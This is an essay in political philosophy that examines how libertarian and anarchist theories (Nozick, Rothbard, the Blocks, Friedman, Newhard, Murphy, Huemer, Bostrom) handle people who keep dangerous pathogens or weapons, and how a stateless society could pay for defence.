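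Nozick also objects that compensating people afterwards divides the gains from exchange unfairly. Suppose a laboratory would pay a householder up to $500 for permission to store something hazardous next door, and he would accept anything above $100. If they bargained, they would settle somewhere in between. If the laboratory may store it without permission and compensate him later, it pays $100 and keeps the whole $400 gain. Nozick has no theory of the fair price, but he sees no reason for one side to get all the benefit, and he thinks the best way to find it is to make the parties negotiate first.

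Compensation may also fail to deter. Let *G* be what a wrongdoer gains if he escapes, *p* the chance of catching him, *C* the compensation he must then pay, *D* the distress of arrest and trial, and *E* the cost of the investigation, which he also has to cover. The prospect of paying is unlikely to deter him if

*p*(*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*)*G*.

If the chance of capture is one in ten and the gain is $1,000, for example, the three costs must exceed $9,000 in total. For an outbreak that investigators may never trace, *p* is very small. Nozick adds that money cannot make up for some injuries, and that the person who causes an injury may not have enough money to pay for it.

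Despite these arguments, Nozick would not ban every act that could cross someone's boundary without his consent. Punishing people for accidents would make ordinary life frightening too, and a driver cannot ask permission of everyone he might hit. When an act does not cause general fear and consent is impossible or very expensive to get, he is willing in some cases to allow the act and require payment. The payment might go only to the people who are hurt, or to everyone exposed to the risk. He finds paying everyone fairer, but the bookkeeping would be enormous.

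### The epileptic driver

Some ordinary activities are more dangerous when certain people do them. Nozick's example is a person with epilepsy who wants to drive. He might drive all his life without hurting anyone, so that a ban would protect nobody, but no one can know this beforehand. A ban would also put him at a great disadvantage in a society built around the car. Nozick concludes that other people may forbid him to drive but must compensate him for what he loses.

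Nozick's principle of compensation generalises the case of the epileptic who is forbidden to drive. People who make themselves more secure by forbidding an action that only might harm others must compensate the person they restrict for the disadvantages the ban imposes. The principle does not cover burglary, which is certain to violate somebody's rights. Nozick measures a disadvantage against the normal situation of other people, so the payment may be less than the person would have gained from the activity. It also excludes costs he would have had anyway. For example, if taxis cost the epileptic $6,000 a year, his own car would have cost $4,000, and he has that $4,000 to spare, the others owe him $2,000.

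Nozick would deny compensation to a man who is stopped from playing Russian roulette on unwilling strangers, and to a manufacturer who has to give up a cheap but dangerous process when he has other ways to earn a living. If the process were the manufacturer's only way to earn a living, Nozick thinks he might have a claim to compensation. Nozick concedes that he has not worked out the details of his principle of compensation and is not completely comfortable relying on it.

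Nozick argues that people should normally negotiate first, so he has to explain why the others may impose a ban on the epileptic instead of bargaining with him. He says that an ordinary purchase leaves the buyer better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him, whereas paying a person not to endanger you only removes a danger that person created. Such a person can claim compensation for his disadvantages but no share of what you gain from being safe. This would help a town that worries that offering to buy vials will encourage people to acquire them. A man who bought a pathogen only to sell it to frightened neighbours could claim at most what he gives up by parting with it, excluding the ransom he hoped for.

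### Keeping something dangerous

Chapter 6 comes closest to the case of a person who merely possesses a dangerous capability. Nozick asks why a country may strike first at an enemy that is about to attack, but not at one that is only growing stronger and might attack later. The probability of war does not explain the difference. If a hostile country spun a roulette wheel with a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of a war on its neighbour, the neighbour could act in self-defence. It could not attack a country that was building up its army, even if experts put the chance of invasion at 2.5 per cent.

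Nozick argues that once the wheel is spinning, the harm can occur without any further decision, whereas the army does harm only if its government later decides to use it wrongly. He therefore allows people to stop a dangerous act if it could cause harm without a further wrong decision, or if it carries out a wrong decision already made, but not merely because it makes a later wrong decision more likely.

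Under this rule, whether the town may act depends on how the pathogen could get out. If the freezer is old and the power often fails, the pathogen could escape without anyone deciding to release it, and the town may act once the risk is high enough. If the containment is perfect and the only danger is that the owner might one day open the vial on purpose, the town has to wait until he decides to. The town may therefore restrict a kind but careless researcher, but not a careful misanthrope who has not yet decided to release the pathogen.

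Nozick anticipates the objection that people who wait may be too weak to stop the wrong when it comes. He replies that it is not absurd to make them wait if the early steps have a decent purpose and involve no commitment to do harm. His example is a rival agency that is gaining strength, and the people it threatens may still be able to fight, flee or find allies. But after a pathogen has been released, they may be unable to do anything. Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether rights may be violated when that is the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

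A rule in Chapter 5 might help the town. If a person knows that an act would violate someone's rights unless some condition holds, he may not do it until he has ascertained that the condition holds. Nozick uses the rule against people who punish suspects without a proper trial. It could also require the neighbour to establish that his containment works before he stores anything. But the rule applies to the town's guards too. Breaking into his freezer would violate his rights if the pathogen weren't there, so the guards would first have to establish that it was, which they may be unable to do without opening the freezer.

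The theory is weaker still against many small risks. Suppose a thousand people keep pathogens in their freezers. Each freezer poses too little danger to justify closing it, but the combined risk is alarming. A state would issue a limited number of licences. Nozick says no protection agency, however dominant, has the right to choose who may continue. The owners could agree among themselves to limit the total, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others cut back.

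Nozick uses the term preventive restraint for restrictions meant to lower the risk that people will violate others' rights, such as curfews, mandatory weekly reporting to an official, gun control laws, and detention of people predicted to commit crimes. He is unsure whether justice allows any of these, because the ban on private punishment is itself a similar precaution. But his test from the case of the two countries rules out restraint when the feared crime depends on a choice the person has not yet made.

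Nozick holds that where restraint is permissible, the people who impose it have to pay. For detention, he imagines a fenced area with resort hotels and recreational facilities, and suggests that it is more than luxurious enough once people start trying to get themselves sent there. He uses the example to show what advocates of preventive detention must be ready to pay for, not as a proposal, and concludes that his principles leave "little, if any, scope" for legitimate preventive restraint.

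The cost depends heavily on what the town wants to control. Taking away a vial may cost almost nothing, since most people live well without one. Compulsory inspection is more burdensome, because other people do not have to let strangers into their homes, but the payment might still be modest. Controlling a skill is much harder, because nobody can confiscate what a person knows. If a thousand people knew how to make the pathogen, and supervising them imposed a burden worth $100,000 a year on each, the bill would be $100 million a year, or $1,000 per person in a town of 100,000 and $1 per person in a country of 100 million.

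Nozick sees such a bill as a useful check. If the public values the added security less than the ban costs the people it restrains, the public will not pay, and he thinks it should then leave those people alone. However, the check works only if everyone who gains also contributes. A protection agency can charge its clients, but it has no obvious right to charge everyone else the ban would make safer, so it might give up a ban worth far more than $100 million.

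### Anarchist replies

In 1977 the first issue of the *Journal of Libertarian Studies* carried replies to Nozick from several anarchists, including Murray Rothbard and Roy Childs. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, revives their case and makes it more rigorous. He accepts that protection agencies could form and that one could become dominant without violating anyone's rights, though he doubts this would happen. He thinks Nozick's argument fails when the dominant agency starts to restrain people who have attacked nobody.

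Rothbard denied that risk alone can justify force. Once fear of somebody's "risky" activities is a reason to coerce him, he wrote, "the sky is the limit", and the minimal state soon becomes a maximal one. Warren adds that Nozick lets the agency act against procedures it knows too little about, as well as those it knows to be dangerous. A neighbour who refuses an inspection leaves the town short of information, so if ignorance were enough to justify force, any refusal would justify a search.

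Childs had already argued in a 1969 open letter to Ayn Rand that a minimal state initiates force if it shuts down a peaceful competitor, and gives up its monopoly, and so stops being a state, if it lets the competitor operate. He later objected that Nozick compensates people who want no state by giving them the state itself, whether or not they accept it. Nozick does let independents refuse the agency's services, but they still may not use their own enforcement methods on its clients. Warren also points out that offering holdouts discounted protection gives people a reason to hold out. Nozick expects few to do so, because the discount goes only to those who would otherwise be disadvantaged and the protection covers them only against the agency's own clients.

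Another contributor, Randy Barnett, argued that compensation repairs a wrong but cannot make it permissible. On his view, only the right-holder's consent can do that, and there is no "just price" for something its owner has refused to sell. Warren partly defends Nozick on the grounds that he claims only that some restrictions on risky conduct violate no right if compensation comes with them, not that people may violate any right as long as they pay. Warren still regards Nozick's claim as a large departure from natural rights as most libertarians understand them.

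Childs and Barnett are more persuasive about protection than about pathogens. Someone who cannot choose his own defender loses a freedom that libertarians value highly, and a discount on the dominant agency's services is a poor substitute. Someone who loses a vial he hardly uses has a much weaker complaint, even if nobody can put an exact price on his loss. Rothbard's objection is more serious because it applies to both cases. If people may restrain a neighbour because of the risk he imposes, they need a way to distinguish that risk from the risks they permit.

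### The search for a threshold

Every theory of rights needs such a line to prohibit the vial in advance while allowing cars and gas cylinders. Nozick considers a threshold based on expected harm, but he cannot see how to set it. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a threshold set at the smallest certain violation would be one cent. If damages for a killing are $10 million, as Murphy assumed, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone carries an expected harm of one cent. The rule would therefore prohibit the vial, but also a great many car journeys. Any higher threshold would permit some expected harms that would count as violations if they were certain.

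Peter Railton made a similar point in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), which deals with pollution as well as risk. If a person's body and land have boundaries that nobody may cross without permission, a trace of smoke crosses them just as a bullet does, and a consistent follower of Locke would have to forbid most industry. Allowing the smoke because it does little harm and much good means weighing harms against benefits, which natural rights were supposed to prevent. Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher sympathetic to libertarianism, argues in *Libertarianism and Pollution* (2014) that strict property rights would permit too little pollution, not too much, as critics of libertarianism often suppose.

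One solution, which Nozick takes from the legal scholar Charles Fried, treats normal risks as a trade. Each person accepts the ordinary dangers that others impose on him in return for the freedom to impose similar dangers on them. This distinguishes the driver from the neighbour without a precise risk threshold, since drivers endanger one another about equally, while the neighbour endangers the town far more than it endangers him. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk never got the benefit of the trade. A worse problem for dangerous capabilities is that if every household in town kept a vial, the risks would be mutual and normal, so the rule would permit the most dangerous arrangement.

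Warren wants to avoid probability thresholds. He would allow force against what people ordinarily recognise as an aggressive action, such as an armed robber trying to enter a house, but not against conduct that only makes a crime more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. The test handles both cases well, but he admits in a footnote that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and the vial looks very much like a dangerous science experiment.

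Other philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and David McCarthy, have defended a right not to be exposed to risks of harm. Such a right would let the town object before anyone fell ill, but it would need limits if people were still to drive. Warren objects to setting those limits by adding up goods and harms. When Nozick returned to ethics in 2001, he held that a society should use coercion only to enforce an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. But a negative right such as the right not to be killed does not settle how large a chance of death one person may impose on another.

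Nobody in this debate has derived a risk threshold from rights alone, though that matters less in extreme cases than Rothbard feared. If a gas cylinder has a one-in-a-million chance of killing five people and a vial has the same chance of killing a million, the vial's expected death toll is 200,000 times as high, and almost any sensible threshold would fall between them. Cases in the middle are harder. Careful people will disagree about both the odds and the benefits of, for instance, a vaccine laboratory that needs live pathogens. A town can set a threshold by convention, as it might set a speed limit, but if the threshold rests only on agreement, it binds only those who agreed. Nozick's dominant agency would apply its own threshold to the neighbour anyway and compensate him for any disadvantage.

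## Nuclear weapons in a society without a state

Rothbard denied that risk alone can justify force, but he condemned nuclear weapons for a reason that does not depend on how likely anyone is to fire them. In *War, Peace, and the State*, Rothbard (1963) imagines that Smith is robbing Jones. Jones may fight and chase Smith, but he may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to stop him. If he kills bystanders, he is at least as much a criminal as Smith. Rothbard thought a man who did this was acting on the slogan "Give me liberty or give them death".

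Rothbard considered it a crime for anyone, whether a private person or a state, to use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon, because nobody can aim one at an attacker alone, as they can a bow or a rifle. He allowed one exception, for a vast region where only criminals live. He put germ warfare in the same class. An article in Mises Wire treats his verdict as the standard libertarian view.

The argument applies more clearly to firing a bomb than to owning one. Someone who only keeps a bomb in a basement has not killed anyone with it and may not have threatened anyone. Rothbard wrote that the existence of such weapons must be condemned, and he considered nuclear disarmament the highest political good of his time. But he allowed force only against an overt act of aggression, and he put the burden of proof on the accuser when it is unclear whether someone is committing one. Under this rule, the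 owner's neighbours would have to persuade a court that keeping the bomb is already a threat to everyone within its range.

### How many people live nearby

*Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* (Block and Block 2000) develops Rothbard's point into a test for any weapon in any place. Under this test, a person may own a weapon if he could use it without harming anyone except aggressors, which depends on how many other people are nearby. The Blocks accept ordinary gun ownership because a pistol locked in a drawer threatens nobody. A critic could object that the same reasoning would also permit machine guns, tanks and hydrogen bombs, and the test is their answer to that objection.

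The Blocks imagine a thousand people spread evenly over Jupiter. Each would have about 61 million square kilometres to himself, so each could keep an atom bomb in his basement. In the Sahara or Antarctica, they would probably forbid a bomb that produces fallout, because it would reach at least a few innocent people, but they might permit a "clean" one or a large stock of TNT. They would forbid any nuclear bomb in a city. On a planet as crowded as a packed telephone booth, they would ban pistols and perhaps knives.

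The number of people a bomb would harm depends heavily on its location. Suppose it harms everyone within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. It would harm about 3 million people in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, but about three in a desert with one person per 100 square kilometres. The Blocks draw the limit on a weapon's power as a curve that falls as population density rises.

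The test works badly for a pathogen, because infected people carry it from the desert to the city. No inhabited place on Earth would be empty enough. But the Blocks apply the test only to weapons. They permit aircraft, nuclear power stations and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses, although an accident at any of them could harm outsiders. The town's neighbour may therefore keep his vial for research but not as a weapon, even though its contents are the same.

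The Blocks give the neighbours' view of an armed bomb more weight than its owner's intentions. A collector who wants a bomb to contemplate may keep the empty casing. The Blocks compare a collector who insists on an armed one to an actor who rehearses by running at a stranger with a rubber knife, shouting "Kill!" The stranger may shoot the actor, because a reasonable person would have thought he was being attacked.

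They admit that this standard gives no precise answer when the owner takes the bomb apart. If he keeps the trigger a mile from the rest, a determined man can still fetch it in a few minutes. If the law forbids this arrangement, it may also have to forbid stockpiles of the copper, zinc and uranium that go into a bomb, which they consider absurd. They can only suggest deciding such cases by context and the judgement of a reasonable person.

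### Who would disarm the owner

Neither Rothbard nor the Blocks say who would take away the collector's armed bomb if he disagreed with this verdict and kept it. In a society of protection agencies, the neighbours would first have to find out about the bomb. They would then presumably hire an agency to bring a case, prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the bomb exists, and send guards. The guards would have to approach a man who can kill them and all the agency's clients.

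Rothbard noted that revolutionaries and the government they are fighting cannot use nuclear weapons on each other, because they live in the same territory and would die together. That restrains an owner who wants to survive, but one who is willing to die, or can make others believe he is, could keep the guards away for as long as he liked.

Murphy (2017), in *Libertarian Law and Military Defense*, expects insurers to act sooner. His example is twenty "former" Navy SEALs who want to open a shop selling sarin, a nerve gas, in the middle of a city. No insurer would promise to compensate the people they might kill, so they could not legally stockpile the gas. This would stop a business that needs premises and customers, but not someone who secretly keeps a weapon in a house he already owns.

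A raid on the collector's house would also protect everyone within range of the bomb, including people who hadn't helped pay for the raid, so each agency would prefer that a competitor take the risk. A state's police would face the same danger, but the state could tax everyone in the city to pay for the raid. To enforce a ban on nuclear weapons without taxes, a stateless society would have to find a way to fund protection that also benefits people who don't pay, which is the problem Friedman thought hardest.

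### Friedman's hard problem

In "The Hard Problem", a chapter of *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman (1995) uses the example of a river that floods many farms to explain why defence against foreign states is hard to provide privately. An entrepreneur who builds a dam cannot protect only the farmers who pay for it, so each farmer is tempted to free ride.

Missile defence works the same way on a larger scale. A crew firing at a missile a thousand miles from its target cannot tell whether the warhead is heading for a client. A force built for retaliation could wait to see who had been hit, but paying clients in New York would still care about a hydrogen bomb on Philadelphia, at least if the wind could carry fallout to them. Friedman also rejects the idea that each village could defend itself, because an invader could destroy one village with a nuclear weapon and the rest would pay tribute.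 He concludes that defence must cover an area the size of a nation and, with the technology of the time, include nuclear forces able to retaliate.

He then looked for ways to pay for it without taxes. One is a unanimous contract, which binds each person to pay only if everyone else signs too. Nobody can free ride, because a single refusal stops the project. But the organiser has to guess what the dam is worth to each farmer. A rice grower may welcome floods and should pay nothing, so wheat growers have a reason to pretend they grow rice. Friedman thought such a contract virtually impossible among 200 million Americans, since one secret supporter of a foreign power could block it.

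The entrepreneur could instead buy the land before announcing the dam and resell it at a higher price afterwards. Let *C* be the cost of protection, *B* the total increase in land value it produces, and *s* the share of the land he owns. Ignoring the costs of buying and selling, he makes a profit if *sB* > *C*. Friedman put the cost of a minimal national defence at $20 billion to $40 billion a year, and its value at about ten times as much. On those figures, owning a little over a tenth of the land might be enough.

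But even a tenth of the United States would be difficult to buy before the other owners noticed and raised their prices. Friedman estimated that estate agents' commissions on all the country's fixed property would come to about $100 billion. The scheme is also weaker for defence than for a dam, because a dam stays built after the entrepreneur has sold his land, while missiles and crews cost money every year. Buyers would pay a higher price for the land only if they believed that somebody would go on paying for the defence.

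The Tannehills suggested that an insurer could sell cover against foreign attack and pay for defence with the money it saved on claims. Suppose defence reduces a customer's expected annual loss from $1,000 to $100 and costs $200 per person. The insurer must charge $300, which leaves the customer much better off than with no defence. But a rival with no army can insure him for $100, because the first insurer's army protects him anyway. Friedman expected the first insurer to lose all its customers.

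He found the same fault in Ayn Rand's proposal that a government pay for defence by charging people to use its courts. Private courts with no army to support would charge less. The government could keep its customers by outlawing those courts, but that would be the coercion Rand wanted to avoid.

In one of his schemes, Friedman imagines private firms taking over every state function except defence over fifty or a hundred years. The state might then find taxes expensive to collect and sell exemptions to whole communities, as the French monarchy once did. Each community would set up a permanent fund to pay for its exemption, and the funds could later agree to take over defence. This divides one large free-rider problem into many smaller ones, but each community still has to solve its own, and the state has to let the funds replace it.

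Other sources would raise only part of the money. Insurers would make a one-time windfall on policies sold before the defence system reduced the risk. People give to charity in wartime, and they tip taxi drivers they will never meet again. Friedman estimated that Americans paid about $2 billion a year in tips, or 5 to 10 per cent of his defence budget. C4SS's *Funding Public Goods* also relies on custom and conscience. An agency could also sell passports, or threaten to leave Hawaii undefended unless its large landowners and insurers paid.

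Friedman admitted that these methods might not be enough. If nothing else worked, he would put up with tax-funded defence, which he compared to bandits who rob the local villages but keep worse gangs away. Defence was the only function of government for which he thought he might have to make this concession.

In the later *My Response to David Osterfeld*, Friedman still considers foreign attack the hardest problem for a stateless society, but suggests that people might train as soldiers for fun. His example is the Estonian Defence League, whose 16,000 volunteers hold military competitions almost every week in a country of 1.3 million. The same proportion of Americans would make a militia of about four million. The Estonian volunteers are unpaid, but a ministry supports them and, Friedman thinks, probably supplies their weapons. Such a militia could make an occupation very expensive, but it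 would have no obvious defence against the invader in his earlier chapter, who destroys one village as an example to the others.

### Newhard and Murphy on private arsenals

The economist Joseph Newhard and Robert Murphy argued over that invader in the journal *Libertarian Papers*. Their exchange grew out of a problem for the proposal. If private defence is cheaper and better, someone ought to be selling it, but Newhard (2016), in *On the Conspicuous Absence of Private Defense*, finds no firm anywhere that protects its clients against states without a state's permission. Mercenary companies do not count because they obey the laws of their home countries.

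Newhard considers five explanations for the lack of private defence. There may be too few customers, entrepreneurs may not have found the right method yet, or the necessary technology may not exist. Voluntary funding may be unable to match taxation, or people who are good at violence may earn more by robbing others than by defending them. He thinks only the inefficiency of voluntary funding would make private defence permanently impossible.

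That seems too hopeful about the incentive to rob. Newhard himself says that an agency with weapons worth billions of dollars would be in an excellent position to exploit its own clients. He expects people who specialise in violence to choose whichever use of it pays better. He gives no reason to think this temptation would fade with time, and a nuclear arsenal would make it stronger.

Newhard (2017), in *Minimum Deterrence as a Vulnerability in the Market Provision of National Defense*, assumes that private defence agencies exist and asks what they would need to survive. Many libertarians favour what strategists call minimum deterrence, the smallest threat of retaliation that would put off a rational attacker. Newhard thinks the non-aggression principle allows nothing beyond this. A foreign government that knew this could gather troops at the border, confident that nobody would fire first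 and that its cities were safe whatever it did.

Newhard therefore wants agencies to have forces that can survive a surprise attack, strike an army before it invades, and destroy enemy cities in retaliation. Arms manufacturers would probably refuse to sell them the best guided missiles, but the agencies might build atomic bombs themselves, since these are 1940s technology. Because such weapons would kill people who have attacked nobody, he advises anarchists to stop applying the non-aggression principle to anyone outside their defence network, while enforcing it ruthlessly inside.

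This arsenal conflicts with Friedman's distinction between an agency and a government, which is that an agency has no rights that individuals lack. If an agency may keep a hydrogen bomb, the collector may keep one in his basement. If only the agency may keep one, it has a right that individuals lack, and Friedman would call it a government. A stateless society therefore cannot consistently ban private nuclear weapons and also rely on them for its defence.

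A threat to retaliate may also be hard to believe, because destroying the attacker's cities saves nobody once the missiles have landed. An attacker who is even slightly unsure whether retaliation will follow may still hold back, so an article in Mises Wire goes too far in concluding that nuclear weapons do not deter a first nuclear strike. But a threat from a for-profit firm is more doubtful, since the firm cannot collect fees from clients who have been killed. Newhard considers letting agencies bluff but concludes that a bluff will work less well than a sincere threat.

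Murphy first replies on legal grounds. In the society he pictures, law grows out of thousands of rulings by independent judges, so nobody could remove the rights of foreigners and leave the rest intact. If judges let an agency threaten a foreign city for the sake of safety, they could also let it arrest and threaten to kill the families of local terrorists. He adds that even Newhard's narrower principle would forbid attacking the city, because some anarchists would be visiting it as tourists.

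He also thinks the arsenal would be a mistake. A foreign government would have little excuse to invade a rich, harmless island in the Pacific unless the island had long-range missiles. Murphy cites Cuba, where Soviet missiles brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in 1962. The example supports him less clearly than he suggests, because the crisis ended with an American promise not to invade Cuba. His other evidence is that only 9 of the world's 196 countries have nuclear weapons. But many of the others have a nuclear-armed ally, and nearly all collect taxes to pay for an army.

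Murphy relies on insurers for defence. A company insuring a group of shopping malls might offer $1,000 for each enemy casualty and $50,000 for each tank put out of action. He concedes in a footnote that each insurer might leave the others to pay, but thinks that ten of them offering $50 each would be enough. Friedman's analysis of insurance partly supports him. Once troops have landed, the insurers have already sold their policies and stand to lose a great deal, so they have reason to pay something. But Murphy also expects them to maintain a missile shield in peacetime, when a rival without that expense could take their customers.

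A stateless society might still survive without a shield. In *Defense Without Government*, the philosopher Michael Huemer counts fifteen countries without a military. The largest, Costa Rica, has been at peace since it abolished its army in 1948. Huemer would start an anarchist society in a region with no disputed territory or resources, preferably among liberal democracies, and rely on guerrilla fighting and nonviolent resistance if that failed. Guerrillas defeated the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Huemer's plan is a better answer than bounties, but it depends on the good behaviour of neighbouring states. Murphy's island might depend on other states even more directly, since he suggests that a coalition of powers could protect it from the rest.

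### The people outside the network

Newhard makes the stronger case that a strict non-aggression principle limits what an agency can threaten, and Murphy makes the stronger case that an agency cannot drop the principle for foreigners and still claim to uphold it. Newhard's proposal would work by endangering people who have harmed nobody. He calls everyone who lives outside the voluntary defence network a "statist", including small children, people who hate their government, and people who would join the network if an agency would take them. He would let agencies spare some of these people as a matter of policy, but they would have no right to be spared.

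Newhard's best defence is that a successful threat kills nobody, and if the arsenal prevents a war, people in the foreign city may be safer than they would have been without it. This is a serious argument, and governments have used it to defend their own nuclear weapons. But Rothbard counted the threat itself as a crime, so even a bluff would break his rule. A libertarian who accepts Newhard's argument has agreed to override innocent people's rights to prevent a greater loss of life, so he can no longer object on principle when a state searches a freezer for the same reason.

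An agency's nuclear weapons would also endanger people at home who had never hired it. Feldman (2011), in *War and Privatization*, argues that it is wrong for private actors to decide to go to war, because the enemy may retaliate against compatriots who had no say in the decision. Murphy's bounties raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since a householder who would rather surrender could have people hunting tanks for money on his street. Elected governments also make such decisions against the wishes of many citizens, but those citizens can at least vote, while people who are not the agency's clients have neither a vote nor a contract with it.

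Taken literally, Newhard's convention would solve the town's problem with the vial. The neighbour has not joined the network, so the non-aggression principle would no longer protect his freezer, and the guards could open it. Unlike Nozick's dominant agency, Newhard's agencies would not owe him compensation for any disadvantage they imposed, and a neighbour who knew that would have a stronger reason to keep a weapon of his own.

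## When one person could kill millions

Few governments have nuclear weapons, largely because the material for a bomb is so hard to make. A private individual who wanted one would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a lot of help, and the neighbours would have many chances to notice. A society without a state loses that protection if one person can make something equally deadly at home with cheap equipment. Michael Huemer, who defends a society without a state, saw this possibility as an argument against liberty that he could not answer.

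### The option Huemer left blank

In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) writes that until recently he thought libertarianism faced no very strong objections. He admits he chose the title to attract clicks. He thinks the argument supports a "pretty intrusive state", though he is not arguing for censorship or prison camps, and he asks readers to find a good response.

He starts with the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years, 100 trillion people have yet to live. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the species therefore has an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would laugh at anyone who worried about such odds.

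Huemer expects future technologies, like nearly all past ones, to let people do more, to require less money, time and skill, and to be open to harmful use. An airliner burns a large store of fuel to carry hundreds of passengers a long way, and the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used the same energy as a weapon. If these trends continue for long enough, he argues, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. He imagines a household gene-editing device that one owner might use to design an unusually cute kitten, and another to design a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and kills like AIDS.

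Huemer expects that if any individual could destroy the species, somebody would do it the next day. He does not think humans are evil or suicidal by nature, but people differ, and he thinks at least one of the 8 billion will somehow decide that destroying everything is a good idea.

The argument doesn't need its first step, since someone who gives no weight to future people still has reason to stop a virus that would kill everyone now alive. The second step is easier to doubt. A reader named Brian replied that a technology is unlikely to go from a minor threat to a world-ending one overnight, so people would probably see a smaller disaster first and could give up their freedom then. That is a fair reason to wait, but waiting works only if the smaller disaster leaves enough time to act.

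Huemer considers three responses. One is for the government to tightly control only the most dangerous technologies, as it does with nuclear weapons. He thinks this has worked because there are so few such technologies, but that nobody may be able to anticipate all the new ones.

People could instead build defences, for example by modifying their bodies to resist engineered viruses. But they would again have to guess which threats were coming, and destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. When the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would build more missiles, which cost less than the defences against them.

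The third response is to monitor everybody closely at all times, especially government officials, so that others can step in as soon as somebody starts trying to destroy the world. Huemer called the fourth response "A better alternative" and left it blank for readers to fill in.

Brian also noticed that Huemer's earlier book on anarchism treats defence as easier than attack. Both claims can be true, because killing people may be easy even when occupying their country against resistance is hard. But the guerrillas who are supposed to protect Huemer's anarchist society from invaders could do nothing about the virus.

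Several readers of *The Case for Tyranny* proposed solutions. One suggested putting monitoring software into dangerous devices instead of watching people, and Huemer answered that owners would disable or disconnect it. Others recommended better moral education. He replied that evolution has shaped people to survive and culture teaches them not to murder, yet some still kill themselves or others. Such influences make murder rare, but not rare enough if each of 8 billion people can kill everyone. Another reader thought that without a state, large digital companies would use the data they already collect to find dangerous people. That might work on the companies' own customers, but a careful attacker could avoid using their services.

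Matthew Skene suggested making manufacturers and sellers heavily liable for what customers do with dangerous products. His suggestion fits the libertarian programme best, though Huemer did not answer it. Skene thought that gun sellers facing such liability would create the best system of background checks ever, almost immediately. The burden would fall on sellers, who have a business to lose, rather than on buyers, who may not expect to survive. Shavell's judgment-proof problem weakens the proposal, because no seller could pay for the harm caused by an epidemic. A court would also have to impose the liability on sellers who had never agreed to it.

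Other readers objected that states are more dangerous than individuals. Huemer accepted that governments create risks to humanity's survival, but said this did not explain how to stop a deranged individual, and that humanity needs a solution to both problems. He later said he was almost certain that humanity would be gone within a year if every individual could destroy it. He thought its expected life would be many orders of magnitude longer if only the largest governments could, because almost everyone wants to survive and a large group is therefore very unlikely to choose destruction.

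The comparison is convincing if the group really makes the decision. Huemer complains in the same essay that an American president controls about 4,000 nuclear weapons and may legally order a first strike at any time, for any reason. The president is also one person, although an election makes it harder for someone who wants to destroy the world to become president.

Huemer does not seem to have supplied the missing answer since. He discussed the problem again in a 2021 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Huemer*. According to a listener's notes, he called it the strongest argument for keeping a strong state, and was interested in an idea called "distributed monitoring" but not ready to support it.

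In July 2026 he argued the other side in *Defense Without Government*. He writes that humans have a pretty good chance of destroying themselves, quite likely through government. Many governments have destroyed a city or killed more than a million people, but no private person or organisation ever has. He suggests that we consider shutting down any organisation with a good chance of eventually killing everyone.

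This record does not refute Huemer's 2020 argument, because only governments had the means to kill millions throughout that period. But it is a separate reason to want less government. Huemer expects the technology that kills everyone to come from the United States government, which has the most money for military research. Ending that research might delay when individuals can copy the results, but it would not help once they could.

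### Bostrom's black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a longer version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided drawing one only by luck, and we can't put a ball back once we have drawn it.

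In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In his main example, "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough.

Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. If it had confiscated glass and batteries, people would have hidden some, and broken glass would have lain around for years.

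Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, the authorities keep control through paid informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing forbidden materials. In his pessimistic version, civil wars continue until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

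- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have the usual wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

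He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom is describing the present world, which already has police forces and armies. If he is right, ordinary state restrictions would fail too. A defender of private protection can fairly reply that the state has no solution either, unless it takes on powers no state has yet had.

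Whether a technology is a black ball depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Most cities would probably survive if five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device. But if the same five people could release a disease that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed. The neighbour's vial is the second kind of danger. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

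Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom leaves the question open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The physicist Michael Nielsen believed for most of his life that open basic research is good for humanity, but the vulnerable world hypothesis has made him doubt that this will always be so. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple instructions that would let someone cause a catastrophe and that nobody could effectively control. He calls the opposite view, that such a discovery is extremely unlikely, the Friendly World Hypothesis. In his experience, many technology enthusiasts assume it without giving a reason.

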